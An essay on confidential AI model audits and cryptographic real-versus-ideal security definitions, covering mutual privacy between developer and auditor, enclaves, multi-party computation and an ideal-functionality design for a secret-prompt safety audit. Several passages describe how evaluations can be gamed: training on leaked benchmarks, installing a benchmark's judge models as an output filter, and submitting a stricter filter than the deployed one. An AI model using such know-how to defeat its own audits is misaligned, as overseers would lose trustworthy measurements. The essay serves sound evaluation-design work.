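# Simulation-Based Security Definitions and What a Confidential AI Model Evaluation May Reveal to Auditors

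## What a confidential model evaluation must hide, and from whom

In a confidential model evaluation, an outside party (the auditor) tests an AI model built by a company (the developer), and each keeps something secret from the other. The developer does not publish the model's inner workings. The auditor brings test questions (prompts) and a method for scoring the answers, and may not want the developer to see either. Outside testing is an established practice. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists twelve reports it produced in partnership with developers between March 2023 and September 2026. Tests in which both sides keep their secrets are newer and much rarer.

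Cryptographers have worked on a general version of this problem for decades. In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a joint result from inputs they each want to keep private, and the field has an exact standard for what each party may learn in the process. Whether that standard suits an AI audit depends first on what needs to be hidden.

### What the developer guards

The first thing a confidential evaluation must hide is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. They are expensive to produce, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its owner, so a thief could avoid any controls the developer had placed on misuse.

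Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, add to this list the architecture (the number, type and size of the model's layers), the training methods, the training data, the procedure for generating answers and the details of the safeguards. A competitor who learns a good architectural technique gets more performance from the same computing budget, even without access to the weights. Someone who learns how the safeguards work can get around them more easily. Some motives for secrecy are harder to defend publicly. A developer may hide its training data to protect itself against copyright claims, and it may prefer to be vague about which version of a model it submitted for testing.

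*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes two fears that people tend to conflate: model theft, in which someone obtains a working copy of the model, and capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough to build a similar one. Protecting the weights helps only against theft, and it doesn't prevent all theft, because the paper also counts distillation, which means training a copy on the model's answers to a very large number of queries. So a developer has some reason to worry even about an auditor who sees only the model's answers.

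### What the auditor guards

A test loses much of its value once the model has trained on it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and others (2024) that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in the training of roughly half of 31 models. It also cites Schaeffer and others (2026), who found that such contamination inflates scores, especially in larger models. Contamination can be accidental, since developers train on enormous quantities of text that may include logged prompts. Prompts about weapons or cyberattacks may also be dangerous in themselves, which gives the auditor a second reason to keep them secret.

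Scoring methods also need protection. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, uses a group of AI models to judge whether each answer violates its standard. MLCommons keeps the exact models, and the rule that combines their verdicts, confidential. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILUMINATE* that a developer who had the models and the rule could install them as a filter on its own system. The filter would block every answer the benchmark would mark as a violation, so the system would get a perfect score even if it were not perfectly safe.

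Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Certain cars carried software that detected the official test from steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and ran the emission controls at full effect only during the test. This was possible because the manufacturer knew the test procedure. An AI developer would not need such elaborate software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

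There is a case against keeping the auditor's methods secret from the developer. After an early audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues quote this remark and reply that the developer could instead give the auditor more access and more information about the model, and leave the auditor to rediscover some of what the developer already knew. This is a fair reply, but it protects the auditor's privacy by reducing the developer's.

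### Taking the other side's word

Auditors mostly reach a proprietary model through an application programming interface (API), which sends prompts to the developer's machines and returns the answers. The weights stay on those machines. The prompts arrive there in plain text, and the auditor has to trust the developer with them. Some developers promise not to store them; OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions "zero-data retention where needed" for outside assessors. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that anyone outside could verify such a promise. An auditor using the API can't tell whether the developer has logged a query or deleted it. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, built a "semi-private" set for commercial models and kept their fully private set away from the APIs.

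FrontierMath shows how informal a promise not to train on test problems can be. Epoch AI, a research group, wrote this benchmark of hard mathematics problems with funding from OpenAI, whose models it then tested. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and had access to the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI held back. OpenAI's promise not to train on the rest was a "verbal agreement", as Epoch AI put it in the LessWrong forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. None of this is evidence that OpenAI broke its word. But an outsider who wanted to know whether a high score reflected mathematical skill could rely only on that agreement and the held-out problems. The held-out problems were better evidence because they did not depend on anyone's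 good conduct.

Alternatively, the developer can hand over the weights, but then the developer must trust the auditor instead of the other way around. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical error and poor protection; no contract could have retrieved the files. Unsurprisingly, Trask and colleagues, who include staff of Google and of several auditing bodies, know of no outside auditor who has received the unencrypted weights of a leading model to keep a benchmark secret. Some auditors, mostly those with close ties to the developer, do receive weights for other high-stakes tests.

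Developers try to cover the remaining risk with non-disclosure agreements. In the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, an unreleased model's outputs and any work the assessor created using the model are confidential, and the assessor must get written approval before publication. METR (2025) disclosed that it reviewed OpenAI's tests of an open-weight model on such terms and had to submit its public post to OpenAI for approval. The terms of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) were looser. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had no right to approve the report as a whole, but each decided which of its own non-public facts could appear in it and could have withdrawn silently before approving any.

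Clauses like these limit what the auditor may repeat but don't affect what it has already learned, and they work only if the developer finds out about a breach. The auditor's contractual protection has the same problem, and a breach is arguably even harder to detect, since a few hundred leaked prompts in a training run leave very little trace.

### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues give the standoff a name and a simple form. Each party has a private set: the things it knows and wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set: the things the other party knows and it needs for the evaluation. A privacy problem exists when something that one party requires is something that the other wants to keep private. When this happens in both directions at once, the parties have a mutual privacy problem. (Readers who go to the paper should know that the sentence explaining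 its first formula swaps the model owner and the evaluator.)

The first of the two overlaps is the inside of the model. Auditors can often test better if they see it, but it is what the developer least wants to show. The second involves the auditor's prompts. The developer has no real need to read them, but it does need assurance that the auditor is staying within agreed limits and keeping its own systems secure. Bucknall and colleagues count assurances as a kind of information, so this belongs in the developer's required set. The easiest way to get the assurance is to watch everything the auditor does, which would also reveal the prompts.

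So part of the conflict comes from how the parties get what they need. If the developer could get its assurance without watching, that overlap would shrink or disappear. Similarly, an auditor running a plain test of behaviour needs to know how the model answers, but doesn't need the weights themselves. The two sets help identify where the parties' needs conflict, but do little more, because they treat each piece of information as something a party either has or lacks. A test score depends on the weights, so disclosing it reveals something about them, and the sets provide no way to state how much.

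### Degrees of access

People who negotiate audits usually describe what the developer gives the auditor in terms of three levels of access. With black-box access, the auditor can send prompts and see the outputs, such as the text of an answer. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, typically including the log-probability of each token, which is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each successive piece of text. White-box access gives the auditor the full model, including its gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would alter the model's behaviour.

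The boundaries between access levels are not fully settled. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, place the raw chain of thought under black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues, who adopted the same three levels, place it under grey-box. An agreement that promises only "black-box access" therefore leaves open whether the auditor may read the model's reasoning.

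The scale also ranks how much the auditor sees of the model but not how much the developer sees of the test, which is the other secret. Black-box access through an ordinary API is the most cautious level for the developer, but it shows the developer all of the auditor's prompts.

### Tools that replace trust, or move it

Bucknall and colleagues suggest using a neutral intermediary who sees the whole evaluation and passes on to each side only what that side should have. This requires no technology, but a suitable intermediary is hard to find. The developer would have to give up some control, and both parties would have to believe that the intermediary was honest, unbiased and able to keep secrets. Cryptography and special hardware offer ways to do parts of this job without an intermediary.

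A commitment is a short string that fixes a secret value without revealing it. A developer could publish a commitment to its weights before an audit, and a later check against the string would expose any change to the weights.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a secret is true and reveals nothing else about the secret. The developer could use one to prove that certain answers came from the weights it had committed to. The two zero-knowledge audit schemes that Bucknall and colleagues discuss protect only the model and assume that the developer sees the whole audit.

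Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets parties compute a joint result from private inputs without showing those inputs to one another. In the classic example, two millionaires want to find out which of them is richer without telling each other how much they have. In an audit, one party's private input would be the model and the other's would be the prompts.

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed report identifying the software the enclave is running, so that both parties can check the program before they send it anything. This shifts trust to the cloud provider and the chip maker, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that users must believe the two will not collude against them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced an enclave-based pilot for a Google Gemini model in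 *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

### One audit, 1,000 prompts

Suppose a developer has a secret model and an auditor has 1,000 secret prompts, each asking for something hazardous. The auditor's scoring method marks each of the model's answers safe or unsafe, and the model passes if at most 20 of them (2%) are unsafe. The developer should not see the prompts, and the auditor should not see the weights. In the strictest version, the auditor doesn't see the answers either and learns only whether the model passed.

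The 2% in the example is invented, but the rest is close to practice. AILuminate's official test has 1,000 confidential prompts in each of twelve hazard categories, and Ghosh and colleagues define a system's score as the percentage of its answers that violate the standard. Most of their grades depend on how that score compares with a reference system's, whereas the example uses a fixed threshold.

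Lawyers for the two parties might well write into the agreement that "the auditor learns only the result". No evaluation could satisfy that clause literally. The auditor knew things about the model before the test began, perhaps from using a public version. During the test, its computers receive messages whose lengths and arrival times may depend on the model, even if the messages are encrypted. The pass itself reveals something about the weights, since it rules out every model that would have given twenty-one or more unsafe answers to those prompts. Presumably neither party means to forbid all of this, but the developer presumably means to forbid some of it. The word "only" compares what the auditor knows at the end with what it would have known in some other situation, which the clause doesn't specify.

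## The real-versus-ideal definition of security

Cryptographers define security by comparing a real procedure with an imaginary world in which a trusted party does the whole job. They call the procedure secure if nobody can get more out of it than they could have got in the imaginary world. The idea developed between 1982 and 2000, starting with a simpler problem than joint computation, which was what an eavesdropper learns from an encrypted message.

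### Learning nothing from a ciphertext

The first public-key encryption schemes, in the 1970s, relied on functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) argued that this isn't enough. A function that is hard to reverse on random numbers may be easy to reverse on English sentences, which are closer to what people usually send. An eavesdropper who can't recover the whole message may also recover part of it. One of their examples encodes a number x as the remainder of gˣ after division by a large prime, for a suitable g. Nobody knew an efficient way to recover x, but anyone could quickly tell whether it was even or odd. They had in mind poker played by telephone, where leaking even one bit about a hidden card makes the game unfair.

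An earlier version of the work, Goldwasser and Micali's *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982), required that an eavesdropper learn nothing about the message from the ciphertext (the encrypted text). This is hard to define exactly because, as Lindell (2017) points out in *How To Simulate It*, the eavesdropper may already know that the message is in English without having learned it from the ciphertext. The 1984 paper avoids this problem by requiring that whatever someone can efficiently compute about the message with the ciphertext, they can also efficiently compute without it. Cryptographers call this property semantic security.

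Lindell's tutorial gives a modern version. An efficient algorithm A tries to guess a fact about the message from the ciphertext, the message's length and some auxiliary information (whatever the eavesdropper knows from elsewhere). For every such A, there must be another efficient algorithm, A′, that guesses right almost as often from only the length and the auxiliary information. Both algorithms get the length because encryption generally doesn't hide it.

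This has to hold for every eavesdropper, including those nobody has thought of yet, but the proof is short. A′ makes up a key, encrypts a string of zeros as long as the real message, gives the result to A and repeats whatever A answers. If A did noticeably worse on the zeros than on the real message, A could be used to tell encryptions of different messages apart, which a good scheme rules out. A′ is called a simulator because it creates a fake version of the real situation using only the information available in the imaginary world.

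### Learning nothing from a conversation

Unlike an eavesdropper, who only studies a ciphertext, someone who takes part in a conversation can influence what they see. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, addressed this for zero-knowledge proofs, where a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true. They required that even a verifier who breaks the rules could have efficiently computed everything it sees by itself, knowing only that the statement is true.

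In one of their protocols, the prover wants to show that a number y is a square modulo x, meaning that some number multiplied by itself leaves the remainder y when divided by x. Such a number is called a root of y, and the prover wants to keep it secret. In each round, the prover sends a random square u. The verifier tosses a coin and asks for a root of u if it lands heads, or a root of u times y if it lands tails, and the prover answers with w. If y is not a square, then u and u times y can't both be squares, so a lying prover fails each round with a probability of at least one half and has less than a one in a million chance of passing twenty rounds.

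The simulator has no square root of y, so it picks the coin toss and the answer w first and then calculates the u that fits them, which is w² for heads and w² divided by y for tails. The resulting record has exactly the same distribution as a real one. The prover can't do this in a live conversation because it has to send u before it knows the result of the toss. If a dishonest verifier chooses its "coin" by some other rule, the simulator guesses the choice and restarts the round when it guesses wrong, which takes two attempts on average.

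Goldwasser and colleagues use the word "view" for everything a party sees, including the party's own random choices. Their example shows how a definition based only on the messages could miss a leak. A verifier secretly picks a number, squares it modulo n and sends the square, and the prover sends back one of the square's roots at random. Anyone could produce a similar pair of messages by choosing a root and squaring it, but the verifier also knows its secret number. Suppose n is 15 and the secret number is 2. The verifier sends 4, whose roots modulo 15 are 2, 7, 8 and 13. If the prover returns 7, the verifier adds 2 to get 9, and the greatest common divisor of 9 and 15 is 3, a factor of n. A reply of 8 reveals the factor 5 in the same way. So half of the time the verifier learns how to factor n, which for a large n could be the prover's most valuable secret.

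A simulated view doesn't have to be identical to the real one, but it must be good enough that nobody can tell. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a judge who receives a sample from one of two sources, X or Y, and announces a verdict of 0 or 1. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient judge D does noticeably better than a guess. In symbols:

|Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]| ≤ μ(n)

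Here n is the security parameter, which sets the length of the keys, and "efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n. The function μ is negligible, meaning that for every positive constant c, it is smaller than 1/nᶜ once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n is not.

### Why a list of demands fails

In secure multi-party computation, each party may have secrets and receive results, so there is more to protect. A natural way to define security is to list the properties a protocol should have, and Lindell and Pinkas (2009) list five in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*. Privacy means that no party learns more than its own result, and correctness means that the result is right. Independence of inputs means that cheaters must choose their inputs without regard to the honest parties' inputs. Guaranteed output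 delivery means that cheaters can't stop the honest parties from getting their results, and fairness means that cheaters get their own results only if the honest parties do too.

The third property is easy to overlook. With some encryption schemes, a bidder in a sealed auction can turn a rival's encrypted bid of $100 into an encrypted bid of $101 and win without learning what the rival bid. A privacy requirement wouldn't prevent this. Lindell and Pinkas stress that their list is not a definition, partly because a list may leave out something important. In the lecture notes *CSE 5854*, Fuller (2018) calls the alternative a "positive definition", which sets out what an attacker may do and treats everything else as a breach.

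Even a complete list would have a problem, because secrecy and correctness depend on each other. *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* (Canetti, 2000) shows this with two small protocols. In the first, Alice and Bob each hold one bit and want to know their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Alice sends her bit to Bob, and Bob announces the result. This reveals nothing that has to stay secret, since each of them could work out the other's bit from the result anyway. The protocol is also correct in the sense that the result always fits some bit Bob might have contributed. But Bob sees Alice's bit before he announces the result, so he can announce whichever result he likes. If a trusted party collected both bits first, Bob would have to choose his bit without seeing Alice's, and if hers were random, he would get the result he wanted only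 half of the time.

In the second protocol, both parties follow the rules. Alice is supposed to end up with a random bit and Bob with nothing. She tosses a coin, keeps the outcome and also sends it to Bob, who ignores it. This leaks her bit. But a simulator can imitate what Bob sees by tossing its own coin, and Alice's bit is random, so the protocol passes both tests if they are run separately. The leak shows up only when someone compares Bob's view with Alice's output. In the real protocol they always match, whereas the simulator's coin matches Alice's only half the time.

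Canetti's definition therefore makes a single comparison between an ideal world and a real one. In the ideal world, all parties give their inputs to an incorruptible trusted party, which computes the function and gives each party its result. In the real world, the parties run the protocol. The protocol is secure if, for every attacker in the real world, some attacker in the ideal world can produce practically the same joint distribution of all outputs, including the attacker's. Because the attacker may output everything it has seen, the comparison covers secrecy as well as correctness.

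The comparison with an ideal process predates Canetti. The pioneering papers on secure computation, by Yao and by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson in the 1980s, explained security only intuitively. Goldwasser and Levin, Micali and Rogaway, and Beaver then wrote formal definitions that all compared a protocol with an ideal process, some more explicitly than others. Most of these definitions did not let the simulator restart the attacker. The security proof for the square-root protocol depends on restarts, so this restriction largely kept zero-knowledge proofs like it out of larger protocols. Researchers had believed they needed the restriction to prove that secure protocols remain secure as parts of larger ones. Canetti showed that this can be proved without the restriction, at least when the parts run one at a time.

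### A party that follows the rules

The definition is simplest for semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol exactly but study everything they see. Lindell states it for two parties with inputs x and y. They want to compute a function f with two results, f₁(x, y) for the first party and f₂(x, y) for the second. A protocol is secure if there is an efficient simulator S₁ such that, for all x and y,

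(S₁(1ⁿ, x, f₁(x, y)), f(x, y)) ≈ (view₁(x, y, n), output(x, y, n))

and a similar simulator S₂ for the second party. The symbols mean the following.

- view₁ is the first party's view of the real protocol: its input x, its random choices and every message it receives.
- output is the pair of results with which the two parties finish the real protocol.
- S₁ receives only the first party's input and result. It also gets 1ⁿ, a string of n ones, which is a conventional way of giving it enough running time.
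- f(x, y) is the pair of results that a trusted party would have computed.
- ≈ means that the two sides are computationally indistinguishable.

The definition requires only that the simulator exist; nobody runs it during the protocol. The simulator needs only the first party's input and result, so that party could have run it by itself. "Learns only the result" therefore means that anything the party can work out from its real view, it could also have worked out from the simulated one.

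The simulator must be efficient, and Canetti gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Let the result be g(x ⊕ y), where x ⊕ y is the bit-by-bit exclusive-or and g is a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Suppose the parties announce x and y to each other and then compute the result. A simulator with unlimited time could reverse g and recover the other party's input from the result, so this protocol would count as secure. But the protocol gives each party the other's input, which it could not have calculated from the result in any reasonable time.

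Each side of the formula is a pair because of examples like Alice's coin. When f is deterministic, it is enough to check separately that the results are correct and that a simulator can reproduce each party's view.

### Four graders and a masked total

Suppose four people grade the 1,000 answers from the example audit, 250 each, and find 3, 5, 2 and 7 unsafe answers. They want to know the total without revealing their individual counts, perhaps because a high count might suggest that a grader is too strict. Cohen's lecture slides, *Secure Multiparty Computation*, contain a well-known protocol for this with six parties.

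The graders do arithmetic modulo 1,001, so the numbers return to 0 after 1,000. Grader 1 picks a random mask between 0 and 1,000, say 412, adds its own count of 3, and passes 415 to grader 2. Grader 2 adds 5 and passes on 420, and grader 3 adds 2 and passes on 422. Grader 4 adds 7 and returns 429 to grader 1, who subtracts the mask and announces the total, 17.

Grader 3 makes no random choices, so its view consists of its own count, 2, the message 420 and the announced total, 17. The simulator for grader 3 receives 2 and 17, picks a random number between 0 and 1,000 to serve as the message, and outputs all three. In the real protocol, the message is the mask plus 8, modulo 1,001. Since every mask is equally likely, so is every message, whatever the first two counts were. The simulated view therefore has exactly the same distribution as the real one, so even a judge with unlimited computing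 power could not tell them apart. The same argument works for graders 2 and 4.

Grader 1 knows the mask, so it needs a different simulator. That simulator receives 3 and 17, picks a random mask and adds 17 to it to get the message grader 4 would send. The match is again perfect, so the protocol is secure against any single semi-honest grader.

The protocol is not secure against two colluding graders. The usual definitions treat colluding parties as one attacker who sees everything that they see, as Alon, Omri and Paskin-Cherniavsky explain in *MPC with Friends and Foes*. Suppose that graders 1 and 3 compare notes. Grader 1 sent 415 to grader 2, and grader 3 received 420 from grader 2, so grader 2's count must be 5. From the total alone, they could work out only that graders 2 and 4 have 12 between them, by subtracting their own 3 and 2 from 17. That 12 could be split in 13 ways, from 0 and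 12 to 12 and 0.

For the same reason, no simulator can exist for this pair. It would receive 3, 2 and 17, and would have to produce a mask and a message to grader 3 that differ by 3 plus grader 2's count. But it receives the same three numbers for all thirteen splits, so it can only guess that count, and for at least one split it guesses right with probability at most 1/13. A judge that knows the true counts can check whether the difference is correct, as it always is in a real view. For that split, the judge's advantage is therefore at least 12/13, which is not negligible.

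Without grader 4, the counts are 3, 5 and 2, the messages are 415, 420 and 422, and the total is 10. Graders 1 and 3 can still compare messages and find that grader 2 counted 5, but now they could also have worked this out from the total and their own counts, since 10 − 3 − 2 = 5. A simulator can do the same subtraction, pick a random mask and produce a perfect copy of everything the two have seen, so their collusion is harmless under the definition.

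The same two people have learned grader 2's count by the same subtraction, and the verdict has changed only because they can now also work it out from the total and their own counts. In a group of three, no protocol for computing the total can keep grader 2's count secret from the other two if they collude.

### A party that cheats

The assumption that parties are semi-honest is convenient but unrealistic. Lindell notes that it makes some problems trivial. For example, a party can "commit" to a value just by remembering it, because the others can rely on it not to change the value. Protocols that are secure against semi-honest parties can also become insecure when a party deviates even slightly. In one of Lindell's examples, a sender holds two bits and a receiver is supposed to learn only the one it chooses. The receiver generates two numbers by two different methods and can recover only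 the bit that goes with the first method. If it uses the first method for both numbers, it gets both bits, and the sender cannot detect this.

The graders' protocol fails too. Only grader 1 can remove the mask, so everyone else has to trust the total it announces. A malicious grader 1 can learn that the others counted 14 in total and then announce 21, which is one more than a passing model may have. With a trusted party, grader 1 could still make the model fail by submitting an inflated count of 100, but it would have to choose that count without knowing anything about the others, so it could not aim for a total of 21. The resulting total of 114 would probably make people more suspicious than 21, which looks like an ordinary narrow failure.

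To cover malicious parties, the definition has to specify what a cheater can do in the ideal world. In Lindell's version for two parties, one of them controlled by the attacker, the ideal world works as follows.

1. The parties start with their inputs, x and y. The attacker may also have auxiliary information, z.
2. The honest party sends its input to the trusted party. The cheater can send its own input or any other input of the same length. It can also abort, in which case the trusted party tells the honest party and everything stops.
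3. The trusted party computes both results from the inputs that it has received and gives the cheater its result first.
4. The cheater tells the trusted party to continue or to abort. If it continues, the honest party gets its result. If it aborts, the honest party learns only that the cheater has aborted.
5. The honest party outputs whatever the trusted party sent it. The attacker outputs anything that it can efficiently compute from the cheater's input and result and from z.

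In the real world, the honest party follows the protocol and the attacker sends any messages it likes on the cheater's behalf. The protocol is secure if for every efficient attacker A in the real world there is an efficient attacker S in the ideal world such that, for all inputs and all auxiliary information,

IDEAL(S, z, x, y, n) ≈ REAL(A, z, x, y, n)

where each side is the honest party's output together with the attacker's. S is again a simulator, but it has more work to do. It usually runs A inside a fake conversation. From A's messages it has to find out which input A is effectively using, because it needs to send one to the trusted party. Then it has to make the rest of the conversation agree with the result that comes back.

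The ideal world also defines what "correct" means when one party cheats. The cheater must name its input at step 2, before it has any result, and the result is correct if it follows from that input. Lindell considers a simpler rule, under which a result is correct if it fits the honest party's input and some input the cheater might have used. Even Bob's announcement in the exclusive-or protocol satisfies that rule. The ideal-world definition doesn't protect against false inputs, because a cheater could also lie about its input to a trusted party.

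The definition also allows an honest party to learn another honest party's private data. Suppose that grader 3 is the only dishonest grader and sends the number 420 to grader 1 without being asked. Grader 1, though honest, can now work out grader 2's count. Grader 2 may mind this about as much as a leak to a dishonest grader, but Alon and colleagues point out that the classical definitions don't treat it as a violation of privacy, because they restrict only what the attacker learns.

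### Why the cheater gets its result first

Steps 3 and 4 make the ideal world worse than it could be. A better trusted party would give both parties their results at the same time. Lindell and Pinkas call that version of the definition "overly ideal" when half or more of the parties may be corrupt, because in general no protocol can achieve it. This includes the two-party case, where one cheater is half of the parties.

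Coin tossing shows why. In a protocol by Manuel Blum, the first party commits to a random bit, the second party replies with a random bit, and the first party opens its commitment. The coin is the exclusive-or of the two bits. Neither party can choose the outcome, but the first party knows it before the second does. If the first party wants a 1 and sees a 0, it can refuse to open the commitment. If the second party then tosses a coin by itself to get a result, the final outcome is 1 three quarters of the time. The first party gets its 1 directly half of the time, and the second party's own toss gives a 1 in half of the remaining cases.

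Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that no protocol can avoid the problem. At each point in a protocol with r rounds, each party has a fallback bit, which it would output if the other party quit at that moment. Before the first message, the two fallback bits are independent, so if they are fair they agree half of the time. After the last message, they must agree. At some point in between, the messages must therefore make agreement more likely, and a cheater can exploit this. The cheater follows the protocol up to that point and looks at its own fallback bit. If the bit has the value it wants, it sends one more message before quitting. Otherwise, it quits immediately.

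Cleve averaged over 4r + 1 strategies of this kind. If honest parties always agree, at least one of them shifts the probability of the other side's bit by 1/(8r + 2) or more. That is about 1.2 percentage points for a protocol with ten rounds and about 0.012 for one with a thousand. Stronger cryptography doesn't help, because the cheater only has to run the honest program and decide when to stop. More rounds reduce the bias, but an efficient protocol can have only polynomially many, so the bias never becomes negligible.

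A protocol that computes every function fairly would have to toss coins fairly, so complete fairness for two parties is impossible in general, though possible in some cases. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, by Moran, Naor and Segev, mentions completely fair two-party protocols for a limited class of functions. Coin tossing can also be completely fair if most of the parties are honest. The paper also gives a two-party coin toss whose bias is at most about 1/(4r), so Cleve's bound is roughly the best possible.

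Cryptographers usually accept the weaker ideal world of steps 3 and 4, and call the resulting guarantee security with abort. It keeps privacy, correctness and independence of inputs, but gives up fairness and guaranteed delivery. Moran and colleagues describe an alternative, proposed by Jonathan Katz, that keeps the fair ideal world but lets a judge tell it from the real one with a small advantage, such as one in a thousand. Neither guarantee implies the other. Security with abort may let a cheater see its result and quit before the others get theirs every time the protocol runs. Katz's version makes this rare, but the small advantage it allows applies to every security property, including privacy.

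### A function that gives everything away

A function may give the first party no output and give the second party the first party's entire secret input, x. The protocol for such a function has one step, in which the first party sends x to the second.

This protocol is secure. The second party's view consists of its own input y and the message x. Its simulator receives y and the second party's result, which is x, so it can reproduce the view exactly. The first party receives no messages, so its simulator only has to reproduce that party's own input. The protocol is also secure against malicious parties. A cheating first party can only send a false x or send nothing, and it could do either in the ideal world. A cheating second party gets only x, which the trusted party would have given it in the ideal world.

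If x were the weights of a secret model, the developer would lose everything it wanted to protect, even though the protocol's security proof is correct. This is possible because the definition compares the protocol with a trusted party that computes a particular function, and takes that function as given. Lindell and Pinkas therefore separate the problem of deciding which functions are safe to compute from the problem of computing them without revealing anything more than the result. Their paper is mostly about the second problem, so they assume that the result is either safe to reveal or important enough to reveal anyway.

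## An AI evaluation written as an ideal functionality

A security proof compares a protocol with a trusted party, so someone must first decide what the trusted party does. Cryptographers write this as a short program, called an ideal functionality, which specifies what the trusted party receives, what it computes and what it sends to whom. In an audit, most lines of the program determine who learns what and who can stop the process, so they are decisions for managers, lawyers and regulators.

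Here is one version for the audit with 1,000 secret prompts. The parties first agree publicly on the number of prompts, the pass mark (at most 20 unsafe answers), a list G of permitted scoring functions, and two leakage functions defined below, L_A for the auditor and L_D for the developer. The trusted party then does the following.

1. It receives a model M from the developer, consisting of weights, inference code (the software that produces answers from the weights) and settings.
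2. It receives 1,000 prompts, together called q, and a scoring function g from the auditor.
3. If g is not on the list G, it tells both parties and stops.
4. It runs M on every prompt and applies g to every answer, which gives a 1 for an unsafe answer and a 0 for a safe one.
5. It hands the value of L_A to the auditor and the value of L_D to the developer.
6. It adds up the marks. The result r is "pass" if the total is 20 or less and "fail" otherwise.
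7. It gives r to the auditor, who replies "continue" or "abort".
8. If the auditor continues, it gives r to the developer. If the auditor aborts, it tells the developer so.

Either party can also abort before step 7. The trusted party then identifies the aborting party to the other and gives nobody a result.

### What each side submits

A model's answers depend on its settings as well as its weights. These settings include the instructions that precede each prompt, how randomly the model chooses words, the maximum length of an answer and any filters. Step 1 lets the developer choose all of them, so it could submit a stricter filter than the one its customers will get. A trusted party can't prevent this. The auditor can insist that some settings become public parameters, fixed before the run, but ensuring that the developer deploys the audited model requires other tools.

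The inference code is a secret input in this program, just like the weights. This does the auditor little harm in the ideal world, because the code runs inside the trusted party and nothing leaves except through the listed steps. On a real machine, hidden code might copy the prompts and send them to the developer. To address this, Trask and colleagues' enclave system has each party submit its code for the other to review, with the sensitive passages blacked out. The enclave checks that these passages call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out, and runs the code once both parties have approved it.

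Their test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did not fully meet this standard. Rewriting the model's software to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so some of the code remained closed to inspection. The team told the auditor, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which accepted this. AVERI had to trust that Google had not written a leak into the closed code.

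The auditor's prompts are simpler, at least if the auditor fixes them all in advance. An auditor who wants to choose each prompt after reading the previous answer needs a different program, in which the trusted party returns each answer before receiving the next prompt.

### Which scoring functions are allowed

Without the list G, step 2 would let the auditor submit any program as a "scoring function". The program could mark an answer unsafe whenever it contains a sentence from a certain novel, and the audit would test whether the developer had trained on that book. If the scoring function could return text instead of a single mark, it could return the answers, which the auditor could use to train a copy of the model. If it could read the weights, it could return them too. The protocol would still count as secure in all of these cases.

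The developer is safest if G contains only one function, which the developer has read and approved. But some auditors keep their scoring method secret so that developers can't install it as a filter. A compromise is to let G contain a class of functions, such as every program that reads one prompt and one answer and returns one bit. The auditor's choice of function stays secret, and the developer knows that the result will be one bit whichever function the auditor submits.

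The compromise exposes the developer to a different risk, because this class also includes a scoring function that marks every answer unsafe and would fail any model. The security definition doesn't protect against such a dishonest input, but a standards body could, by reviewing the scoring function in confidence and signing a commitment to it. The trusted party would check the signature in step 3, and the developer would know that someone other than the auditor had reviewed the function.

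### What each side receives

The program gives both parties one word. It could also give the auditor the number of unsafe answers, a score for each kind of hazard, or every answer in full. Auditors have good reason to ask for more, because a scoring function makes mistakes and an auditor who never sees an answer can't find those mistakes.

Both versions of the "double-blind" evaluation hide the prompts from the developer and the weights from the auditor, but they differ in what the auditor receives. In the general scheme that Trask and colleagues describe, the auditor gets aggregate scores. In the test with AVERI, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them by hand. The trusted party would therefore give the auditor different outputs in the two ideal functionalities, and a developer might well agree to one and refuse the other.

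What the program reveals to the developer needs the same care. A developer whose model fails will want to see the prompts the model failed on, so that it can fix the problem. But if the program reveals those prompts, the auditor can't safely reuse them.

### What leaks anyway

Real protocols usually reveal some information that nobody wanted to reveal but that would take too much extra computation or communication to hide. The definition of secure encryption allows for this by giving the simulator the message's length. Definitions for joint computation use a leakage function, which is a stated function of the secret inputs whose value the ideal functionality reveals in addition to the result.

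Each party's simulator then gets one more input. For semi-honest parties and a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the evaluation is secure if there are efficient simulators S_A and S_D such that, for all M, q and g,

S_A(1ⁿ, q, g, r, L_A(M, q, g)) ≈ view_A(M, q, g, n)

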